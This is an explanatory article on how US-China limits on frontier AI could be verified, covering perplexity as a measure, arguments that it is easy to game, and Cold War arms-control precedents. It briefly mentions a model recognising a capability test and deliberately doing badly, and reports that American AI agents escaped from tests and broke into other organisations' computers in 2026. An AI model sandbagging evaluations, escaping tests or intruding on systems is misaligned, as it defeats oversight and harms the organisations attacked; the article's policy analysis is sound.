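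Any such limit needs a ruler. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. For *n* pieces:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, and a value of 4 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

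Perplexity is attractive for verification because it is a single number, it usually falls smoothly as a model improves, and a tester can calculate it without learning how the developer trained the model. Outsiders can already measure it for any Chinese model with open weights, which makes those models easier to check than the closed American ones.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also wrote that perplexity is easy to game and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could keep a model's perplexity just within the limit while training it to write better code or plan longer projects. Similarly, when the SALT agreements limited launchers,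 the superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

A set of difficult tasks would measure ability more directly, but a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Inspectors would also have to know that they were testing the facility's most capable model. If they cannot count the training runs, they cannot be sure of this, however they measure ability.

The proposal addressed labs, whose reasons to race differ from those of governments. American labs could agree on a limit among themselves, and auditors could check it within one country, though competition law might prevent such an agreement. An agreement that included DeepSeek and Moonshot would need at least the Chinese government's consent, and probably its inspectors.

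### Does rivalry block agreement or prompt it?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a rivalry that frightened both sides into cooperating. During the crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

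The crisis made both leaders more eager for an agreement, but the problem of inspection still held up the test ban for months. They succeeded when they settled for a treaty that each country could check from its own territory. Khrushchev had other reasons to sign, including a growing quarrel with China, which was developing its own bomb.

Rivalry has also blocked agreements. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to stop considering the second SALT treaty, and it never came into force. Both governments still largely kept to its limits for several years, partly because each could see that the other was doing so.

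Events in 2026 have so far fitted this pattern. Trump became more interested in talks in a year when American AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, and both governments have reason to fear such accidents. They agreed on a telephone line, which costs almost nothing, and on principles, though nobody can check whether they follow them. They have not agreed to limit anything, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect those controls to strain the improved relationship.

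A serious accident might change what the leaders want, but they could not quickly develop the means to verify an agreement. Negotiators were able to finish the 1963 nuclear test ban in less than two weeks because scientists had spent five years establishing which explosions they could detect. American and Chinese officials have announced no comparable joint work on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit of large economies in Miami, and could commission such work there without asking any lab to slow down.
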